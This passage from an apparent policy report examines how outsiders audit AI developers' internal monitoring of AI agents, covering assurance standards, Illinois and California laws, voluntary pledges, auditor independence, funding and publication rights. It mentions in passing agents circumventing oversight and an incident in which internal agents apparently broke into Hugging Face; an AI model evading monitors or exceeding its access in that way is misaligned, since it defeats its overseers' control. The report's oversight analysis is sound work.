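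A named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would be accountable for the response to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. This second step matters because the senior employee may have reasons to play down a finding, or may lack the authority to make the company fix a problem that is expensive to fix. Charnock and colleagues don't specify what should trigger escalation to the board. An auditor and a developer would do well to agree on the triggers beforehand, for example by escalating any serious flag that nobody reviewed within a week.

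The reviews so far have followed only parts of this programme. METR's pilot at Anthropic covered most of the proposed checks on coverage and accuracy, but its public account doesn't mention any test of how staff escalate and review flags, or describe a formal route for unresolved concerns. Anthropic did fix one gap in coverage less than a day after METR identified it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Apollo's later pilot at OpenAI covers agreed claims about specific models, which is narrower than the three areas.

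### Conditions set by the evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI models, has endorsed embedded assessments and published minimum conditions for the evaluator's independence in them. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Forum requires evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any reward that depends on the findings. These conditions give readers more reason to believe a good audit, but they don't ensure that the auditor examines monitoring well.

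The Forum also has a more general standard for evaluations, AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped to write it, describes how it applies AEF-1 when it tests what models can do in biology. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It chooses its own methods, controls the analysis and discloses which versions it had access to. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

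Most of this would transfer easily to audits of monitoring. Instead of model versions, the auditor would list the logs, monitors and review queues she could inspect. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports omitted crucial context of this kind, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to models.

SecureBio's precautions against leaks would be harder to apply to audits of monitoring. It keeps some test tasks entirely private and gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't improve their results by working on particular questions. MINT Research reports on a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. An auditor of monitoring also needs tests that the developer hasn't seen. But when a monitor misses a test case, the developer needs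 to know why to fix the monitor, and the case is then of little use as an unseen test. The auditor could keep a separate set of unseen cases to check whether the fix works more generally.

### What developers already ask of outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum report describes practices that the Forum's member companies use or are considering, but it does not prescribe a standard. It mainly covers assessments of what models can do and of the safeguards around them, and it leaves out broader auditing and checks of regulatory compliance. Still, the three functions it describes for outside assessment help to distinguish tasks that are easily grouped together as "audits".

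In *confirmation*, an outsider checks the developer's own work. She might repeat the test behind a reported catch rate, especially if the result only just exceeds the target. Models don't always respond the same way twice, so a small difference between the two results needn't mean that anyone made a mistake. She might also review the test's design to see whether the examples of misconduct resemble what agents do in practice. She can also examine the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion that internal use is safe. The Forum lists common errors in such reasoning, including treating a lack of evidence of a problem, such as a quarter without alarms, as evidence that there is no problem. It also notes that a reviewer who sees only documents learns how a system is designed but not how it operates.

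In *robustness* work, the outsider chooses her own methods. For monitoring, she would write her own test cases and decide which parts of the chain to examine. This can reveal a problem that the developer's tests have missed, but two outsiders may use such different methods that readers cannot compare their results.

*Supplementation* means lending the developer expertise or extra staff. For instance, a specialist in computer intrusion might help design a better test for monitors. This is useful, but it isn't an audit, and the same specialist would be a poor choice to judge the test later.

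The Forum advises that confirmation may be enough for models far below dangerous capability thresholds, and that models near or above them might also benefit from robustness work. For internal monitoring, the choice should also depend on the agent's access. If a mediocre model has permission to delete production data, its monitoring should be independently tested.

### Certificates and reports that companies already hold

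Large AI companies already pay outside auditors to examine their security and management. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic have SOC 2 Type 2 reports on services they sell to businesses. Accountants write these reports using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria, which every SOC 2 report covers, require a company to monitor its systems for anomalies, assess possible security events and respond to incidents.

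The company describes the system and lists the controls it relies on to meet the criteria, and the auditor tests those controls. If a developer listed "safety staff read every serious flag from internal agents within four hours" as a control, the auditor in a Type 2 audit would sample flags from the whole period and report any that were read late, which would be strong evidence of whether the control worked. But a company can meet the criteria with ordinary controls against intruders, and a report on the service it provides to customers may not cover its internal agents. Even a report that did cover them would not normally measure how much misconduct the monitors catch. The public would rarely see the findings, because companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers and others who sign a confidentiality agreement.

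ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which means the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certified organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The standard's reference controls include keeping event logs and monitoring AI systems in operation. This monitoring mostly means checking that a system performs as intended, and it need not involve reading an agent's logs for signs of misconduct.

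The organisation also defines the scope of its certificate and can exclude reference controls if it justifies the exclusion. A certificate can therefore provide some evidence that a developer has people and procedures for managing AI risks, but it doesn't show that monitors read 99.9% of internal runs or that anyone acts on flags raised overnight. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, and fourteen months later METR found weaknesses in its internal monitoring. The two results are compatible because the certifier and METR examined different things.

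An auditor of monitoring should still ask for both documents. If a SOC 2 auditor has already tested who can change production code, the monitoring auditor may be able to rely on some of that work when she checks who can alter a monitor. She first needs to confirm that the SOC 2 audit covered the monitoring system and the same period as her own audit.

### Rules for the auditors themselves

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, including requirements on their auditors' competence and how they conduct audits. It gives readers more reason to trust a certificate but doesn't extend what the certificate covers, so even a competent certifier won't measure a monitoring system's catch rate if ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require it.

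The UK government is also working on the problem of auditor quality. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (July 2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Two months later, the government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The government plans to bring together interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for assurance work, and guidance on the information that assurance providers need from the companies they examine. It favours professional certification as a starting point and has announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

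The roadmap covers AI across the whole economy, including products such as recruitment software, and contains no procedure for auditing a developer's internal monitoring. An auditor certified under a future UK scheme might never have seen an agent's log. The planned guidance on access to information could be more useful, because a developer that refused to show auditors its review queue would at least have to explain why it was departing from accepted practice.

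The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance on third-party evaluation. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The network mainly works on measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do, so an auditor of internal monitoring would have to adapt the guidance.

### Which standards auditors have used

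Auditors routinely use SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, but usually not to check whether monitors catch misbehaving agents. The proposals best suited to monitoring have been only partly tried. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged some very recent model assessments to be at AAL-1, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 remain research goals.

| Standard | What the auditor would do about internal monitoring | Reliance on the developer | Use in practice |
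|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Read company documents and interview key staff | Takes most statements at face value | Some assessments of models |
| AAL-2 | Sample logs, escalation records and past incidents | Assumes no active deception | Reviews so far match it only in part |
| AAL-3 | Follow it continuously, with authority to examine anything | Looks for most kinds of concealment | On paper |
| AAL-4 | Verify it with tamper-evident records and separate teams | Assumes determined cheating | On paper |
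| Embedded-assessment recommendations | Test coverage, accuracy and the handling of flags on live systems | Checks statements against systems, staff and records | In part, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded work | Keep control of the report; no set tests | Limits the developer's influence on findings | No complete example among the reviews described here |
| AEF-1 | Disclose access, methods and redactions; no set tests | Limits the developer's influence on findings | Assessments of models |
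| Frontier Model Forum report | Check the developer's tests or run new ones | Depends on the function | Describes members' work with outside assessors |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Test any monitoring controls that the company lists | Company describes the system and its controls | Routine for business services |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Check that the company has a system for managing AI | Company defines the scope | Certificates at several companies, including Anthropic |
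| ISO/IEC 42006 | Nothing directly; it governs certifiers | Not applicable | Bodies that certify under ISO/IEC 42001 |
| UK roadmap | Nothing directly; it concerns the assurance profession | Not applicable | Government plan |

An auditor starting next month would probably do best to combine several of these standards. She could follow the embedded-assessment recommendations on access and on which subjects to examine, SOC 2 on sampling over a full period, and the AI Evaluator Forum on the auditor's control over the report. She would need the developer's agreement, because none of these documents gives an outsider a right of access.

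## What laws and public commitments require

The US state of Illinois will give auditors a legal right of access starting in 2028. Elsewhere, a developer may have to publish its safety policy, report serious accidents or let outsiders test its models, but it can refuse to let anyone examine how it monitors its own agents. Since September 2026, some developers have promised more than any law requires of them.

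### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Its audit requirement covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first meets this definition if that is later, such a company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that neither California nor New York law contains anything like this annual audit.

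Section 10 requires the company to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This would include an agent that gets round a monitor, so internal monitoring falls within the audit. But Section 10 doesn't specify what monitors must read, how much they must catch or who must respond, so the developer decides how much detail to give. The section also covers only risks of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so a stolen password matters under the Act only if it could contribute to something on that scale.

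The auditor must have experience of working with experts in the safety of these models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. Logs, flags and incident registers are surely materials. A live monitoring system might not be, so the auditor might have no right to run test cases through it. The Act also does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. An auditor could therefore work on site for weeks and still have far less access than an embedded assessor would.

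The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and describe the audit's methods. It must also include "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to implement them and given those people enough power. This last requirement could be useful because it gives an Illinois auditor a reason to ask who has the authority to restrict agents. Carlucci and colleagues found no one named in the published policies as having that authority.

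The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove information as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and could probably use one of those grounds to justify removing the description of almost any specific weakness in its monitoring. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for the report, but their copy will have the same redactions.

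The Act doesn't specify the period an audit must cover. An auditor could examine the controls on a single date, as in a SOC 2 Type 1 report, or their operation over a year. The words "comply with" and the requirement to follow generally accepted auditing standards both favour the longer period, but a developer could argue for a single date. The legal duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an audit in the first weeks of that year would cover very little conduct subject to that duty.

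A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so an unfavourable published report would probably worry most developers more than the fine.

### California, New York and the European Union

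California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the model for much of the Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the two, together with New York's RAISE Act, as versions of one template. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that covers internal use and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. No outsider has to check the summary, so if a developer reported that its monitoring keeps the risk low, officials would have no independent evidence for or against the claim.

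Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high threshold for what counts as one. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require developers to undergo audits either.

California passed two further laws in September 2026, both about auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require developers to hire one. It does give them a small incentive, because if someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

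AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, a review of monitoring would seem to count if the framework promises monitoring, but might not need registration if the framework doesn't mention it.

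For audits of monitoring, the most useful rule in AB 1405 is that the auditor's report must describe any matter within scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gap in the evidence, systems or access available. An auditor who never saw the queue of flags awaiting review would have to report that. However, the law only requires the auditor to give this report to the developer, so the public may never learn about the gap. AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, which would stop a firm from helping to build a monitor and then certifying it.

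Governor Gavin Newsom shortened the timetable in an executive order on 18 September. He told the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should go further. One proposal was to make developers host a verification organisation on site for regular audits, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Another was to extend the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control such as the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that the governor's office doubted whether the existing definition covered them.

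In recommendations released on 18 November, the experts urged the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This wording is broad enough to cover the period when only employees and internal agents use a model. But the announcement leaves open the order's question of whether the verifiers would work on site.

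CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the group would license auditors and consider letting state officials assign them to developers. It would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The legislature would have to pass all of these proposals.

The European Union requires outside evaluation of models, but not of developers' internal monitoring. The EU's AI Act began imposing duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models in August 2025, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Charnock and colleagues quote the clause that requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A developer can satisfy this by giving evaluators API access to the model, which reveals nothing about the developer's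 internal monitoring.

### Promises without legal force

On 29 September 2026, some of the largest AI companies joined a voluntary accord at the White House. Under the accord, as Avani Desai (2026) summarises it in *Schellman CEO*, developers should watch for risks, set up their own controls and have outsiders test them. Monitoring of internal agents is one of these controls, and it is better to test whether it works than whether the company follows its own framework.

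But Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. This is a serious weakness because two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain business from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct. A developer could have a consultant spend two days reading its monitoring policy, then say it had honoured the accord.

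The heads of two developers had already made a more specific promise that month. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators, whom he considers key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support. Neither pledge guarantees an audit of monitoring, because the scope depends on the contracts each company later signs, and either company can withdraw its pledge without breaking any law.

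Developers' own safety frameworks contain older and weaker promises. Anthropic's provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI's commits the company to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind's refers to external evaluations, again "as appropriate". An auditor could rarely find a developer in breach of such a clause, since the developer decides what is appropriate. The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses also concern evaluations of models, so even read generously, they would not oblige either company to have its monitoring checked.

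*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on how much they commit developers to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal audit, meaning a company's own independent checkers.

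Some of these low scores reflect a demanding standard. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk management is young. They also scored what companies had written down, so a company with good undocumented practices would score badly. But a framework that matched the best company's score on each criterion would reach 54%, which shows that companies could promise far more by adopting practices that others already have. The gap is widest for governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median is 20%.

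Stelling and colleagues' most important finding for auditors is that the commitments are often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them. Illinois will require auditors to make that judgement, so developers will have to write more precise frameworks before 2028 for the audits to mean much.

| Rule or promise | Outside check | Starting date | Does the check reach internal monitoring? |
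|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of compliance | 1 January 2028 | Yes, as far as the framework describes it; beyond that, uncertain |
| California SB 53 | None | January 2026 | No; the developer reports on internal risk itself |
| California SB 813 | None; sets criteria for verifiers | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Only if a developer volunteers |
| California AB 1405 | None; registers auditors | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Only if somebody commissions an audit |
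| New York RAISE Act | None | 1 January 2027 | No |
| EU code of practice | External evaluation of models | AI Act duties began in August 2025 | No |
| White House accord | Assessment of internal controls | Agreed on 29 September 2026 | Probably, but with no minimum standard |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | Embedded evaluators | Announced in September 2026 | Depends on the contract |
| Safety frameworks | External evaluation at the developer's discretion | Varies | Not under the clauses quoted above |

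### A gap that the framework never mentions

Suppose a developer in Illinois publishes this sentence in its framework: "Automated monitors review the activity of AI agents that write code for the company, and safety staff investigate serious alerts." The sentence is true, but the company also runs thousands of agents in tests of new models without monitoring them. OpenAI had a similar gap before the Hugging Face break-in.

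An auditor in 2028 first checks the framework. The Act requires it to describe how the developer approaches risk from internal use, and it does. Because the Act sets no minimum for what the approach must include, the auditor cannot call the framework deficient for leaving out tests. The auditor then compares the company's conduct with the description. Monitors did read the coding agents' activity, and staff did investigate the serious alerts, so the developer has complied, even though the audit has not covered the unmonitored agents.

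The required assessment of internal controls gives the auditor a better chance of finding unmonitored agents. On a broad reading, the assessment covers every control on catastrophic risk, and an auditor could hardly assess monitoring in detail without asking which agents it misses. On a narrow reading, it covers only the controls that make the developer carry out its framework. The Act's wording supports either reading. Its reference to the senior personnel responsible for "such implementation" points towards the narrow one, but it does not expressly limit the assessment to those controls. The choice also affects access, because the auditor is entitled only to materials reasonably necessary for the duties the Act imposes. A developer that prefers the narrow reading could therefore refuse to hand over a list of its test environments.

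Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the audit covers compliance with the whole section. If the company has told journalists that it monitors all its internal agents, the unmonitored tests could make that statement unlawful, even though the framework did not promise such monitoring. The auditor would then have good reason to check the claim. The developer could still defend itself by showing that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, for example because the safety team had not known about the tests.

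So a compliance audit might catch the gap, but an auditor could do everything the Act clearly requires and still miss it. Unless the company had publicly claimed otherwise, an auditor who found the gap would probably have to report it as a weakness in internal controls, not a violation, and the weakness alone would not lead to a fine.

The fines also make the problem slightly worse, because a developer can be penalised for failing to monitor test agents only if its framework includes them. Legislators could remove the advantage of leaving them out by requiring every framework to list all the settings in which agents run and the monitoring in each. Omitting the tests would then be a deviation, and the auditor would have a list to check against the company's computing records. The Californian experts' proposal that the state set the baseline would allow such a rule.

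### Whether the law should require audits

The main argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary ones depend on the developer's consent. A company that suspects its monitoring is poor has the most reason to refuse, and it can always cite a legitimate concern, such as the security of its models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, also fears that companies will commission tests to reassure the public without really intending to find problems. She says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that strong legal requirements can prevent this.

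In the same article, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, makes the opposite point. He says that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. In the Illinois example above, a developer could do the minimum by giving its auditor the framework, its coding agents' logs and a place to work, and declining to answer questions about anything else.

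The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because there was no objective way to judge an auditor's quality, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a committee hearing. Illinois legislators considered a similar worry and kept the audit requirement. One legislator, Didech, told Rewind 93.5 that specialist firms and the large accounting firms already had the necessary capabilities. That is probably true for checking documents and sampling records, but much less certain for testing whether a monitor would catch a capable agent, which very few people outside the developers have tried.

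So far, voluntary reviews have gone deeper than those required by law. In a pilot at Anthropic that no law required, METR tested part of a live monitoring system and found real faults. OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but they had limited access and were studying how the agents had behaved. Both companies chose to allow these reviews, so we can infer little from them about what a less willing developer would do.

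On balance, the case for a legal duty is stronger, as long as the law specifies what the auditor must examine. O'Shaughnessy's objection applies mostly to a low minimum, so a higher one would answer much of it. A compulsory annual audit also needn't replace the voluntary work. If an embedded evaluator met the Illinois conditions on competence and financial independence, the Act would allow the developer to hire that evaluator for the statutory audit as well. The evaluator would already know about the agents that the framework leaves out.

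## Independence, funding and the right to publish

Illinois will ban audit fees that depend on the result, but each developer will still choose and pay its own auditor. Elsewhere, the contract between the two mostly determines who pays, whom the auditor can talk to and what she can publish. These terms affect how far her report can be trusted, because readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the auditor. She should agree on them before starting work, because once she has found something embarrassing, the developer has a reason to refuse her the right to publish it.

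### Who pays

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic appointed Accenture, a consulting company and existing business partner, to evaluate its models from the inside. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test the models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) points out this contrast between current and preferred funding in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

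On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions. Like the AI Evaluator Forum's rules, these conditions exclude evaluators that do other significant business with a developer or whose fee depends on the findings. They also exclude evaluators that AI developers own or govern. Accenture's existing partnership with Anthropic makes it hard to see how it meets the condition on other business. Its consultants help businesses and governments deploy AI, so a harsh report on Anthropic could hurt other parts of Accenture's business.

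Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion protects its independence from Anthropic less than it might seem, because the part of a firm that does an audit can depend on a client that the whole firm doesn't need. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its revenue. But Enron was the biggest client of Andersen's Houston office, which ran the audit, and more than half of the $52 million was for consulting and other work besides the audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole probably meets that requirement. Whether Faculty does depends on how much of its income comes from Anthropic, and readers of its reports should be told how much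 that is.

METR, by contrast, uses its own funding for its work inside Anthropic, and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It can afford this because donors are currently generous. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors who give because they fear AI can influence an evaluator in the opposite direction, since it may find it easier to raise money with an alarming report than with a dull one. METR could address both concerns by listing its large donors and their stakes in developers in each report.

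Unpaid evaluators often accept help in other forms. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as acknowledging that companies had given it non-public access and computing credits. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is taking no payment for its current pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Auditors need this kind of support to do the work, but a developer that controls the computing budget also controls how many logs they can analyse. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in API credits, and an auditor with a tenth of that would have had to leave most of the material unread. The contract should therefore fix the budget in advance.

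### Who chooses the auditor and her team

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* consider a threat to independence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The agreements differ so much that readers can learn very little from their shared label, "embedded assessment".

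- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to test its four claims about whether models subvert their developers.
- **METR** will make its open-ended search of one large training run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed provisionally on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring, but its scope was still under discussion when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) described the plans.
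- **Transluce** has six weeks, beginning in early December, to review the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training. The two intend to follow this with a broader assessment in early 2027.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

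Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, and he is right. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not a check on OpenAI.

OpenAI also decides how much each assessor can examine. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. The article, which discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what outsiders investigate. That standard is too strict for a voluntary review, since any company that lets outsiders in will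 set some limits. A better test is whether readers can find out what the limits were. Transluce does well on this test because it can request more access during the pilot and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

A developer can also influence an audit's result by choosing who is on the audit team. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are legitimate, but the company could easily use "confidentiality" to exclude a researcher who has publicly criticised it. The auditor should ask for written reasons for each rejection and for the right to report the number of rejections.

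Evaluators' later jobs can also affect their independence. AI companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals, according to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), and waiting periods are one protection. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. But a ban on joining rivals doesn't stop an evaluator from going easy on a company because she hopes to work there, so the ban also has to cover the company she audited, as the one-year rule for senior American bank examiners does. A waiting period should also apply to people who move from an AI company to an auditor, so that engineers don't judge monitors they recently built. Long waits will put off some recruits in a field this small, so there is a case for the auditor's employer paying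 people while they wait.

### What employees can tell an auditor

Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told WXPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because outsiders learn from employees what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

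Interviewing only people on a list approved by the developer is a poor way to find out how staff handle flags. The review team's manager will probably describe the procedure correctly, but the auditor also needs to talk to people who reviewed flags, such as those on the night shift, because they know whether it was followed. If the developer insists on a list, it should at least include every employee in certain roles, such as everyone who reviewed flags during the audit period, and the auditor should choose whom to interview from it.

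Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is sensible because it keeps one employee's misunderstanding from becoming a published finding. How restrictive it is depends on what records the auditor can see. If a reviewer says that her team left serious flags unread over two weekends, an auditor with access to the queue can confirm this from the dates without the company's help. But if she says that her manager pressed the team to close flags quickly before a launch, there may be no record available to the auditor, who could then publish the claim only if the developer attested to it.

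If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Financial auditors follow a stricter rule. They ask managers to sign a letter confirming certain facts, which adds to the other evidence, and normally can't give an opinion if the managers refuse. An auditor of monitoring could similarly give no opinion on any claim that depends on a statement the developer won't confirm.

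All of this assumes that employees are willing to talk. In early October 2026, the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accuses them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, the three replied in a letter to the board that they had acted within their duties and that their dismissal had frightened those who remained. Most of the letter, however, was about the danger that people will no longer be able to follow the reasoning that models write out. An OpenAI research manager wrote in an internal note that he fully agreed with their recommendations on this, and that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns.

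Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the three broke a reasonable rule or did their jobs. Either way, their former colleagues may be less open with auditors, because an employee who isn't sure which disclosures are allowed will probably say as little as possible, even to an auditor the company has invited in.

California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention outside auditors, so the audit contract has to protect both the auditor and the staff she interviews. It should state that answering the auditor's questions is part of an employee's job, that the developer will not punish anyone for an honest answer, and that the auditor can hold interviews without a manager present. METR proposed private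 staff interviews to developers in October. The auditor also needs a promise that the developer won't sue her over findings she reached in good faith, and an explicit right to report serious danger to the authorities.

### What the public gets to read

Anthropic gives its evaluators different publication rights across three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Only METR is in the third tier so far. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR's publication rights are similar to those in the second tier.

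Requiring a developer's approval to publish reports can mislead readers even if the developer never changes a word. Suppose ten evaluators each examine one part of a company's safety work and four reach unfavourable conclusions. If the company approves all six favourable reports and one unfavourable one, 86% of the published reports are favourable, compared with 60% of all ten. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, has already published one pilot review, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the next review. Readers should still treat any report that needed approval as a selected one.

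Redactions are easier to defend, because a public description of exactly what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it, and because developers have commercial secrets. The important questions are which reasons allow a redaction and whether the auditor can tell readers that something was removed.

| Review | What the developer can keep out of the public report | What the auditor can tell readers about it |
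|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | Not what OpenAI redacted |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
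| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories defined beforehand | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |

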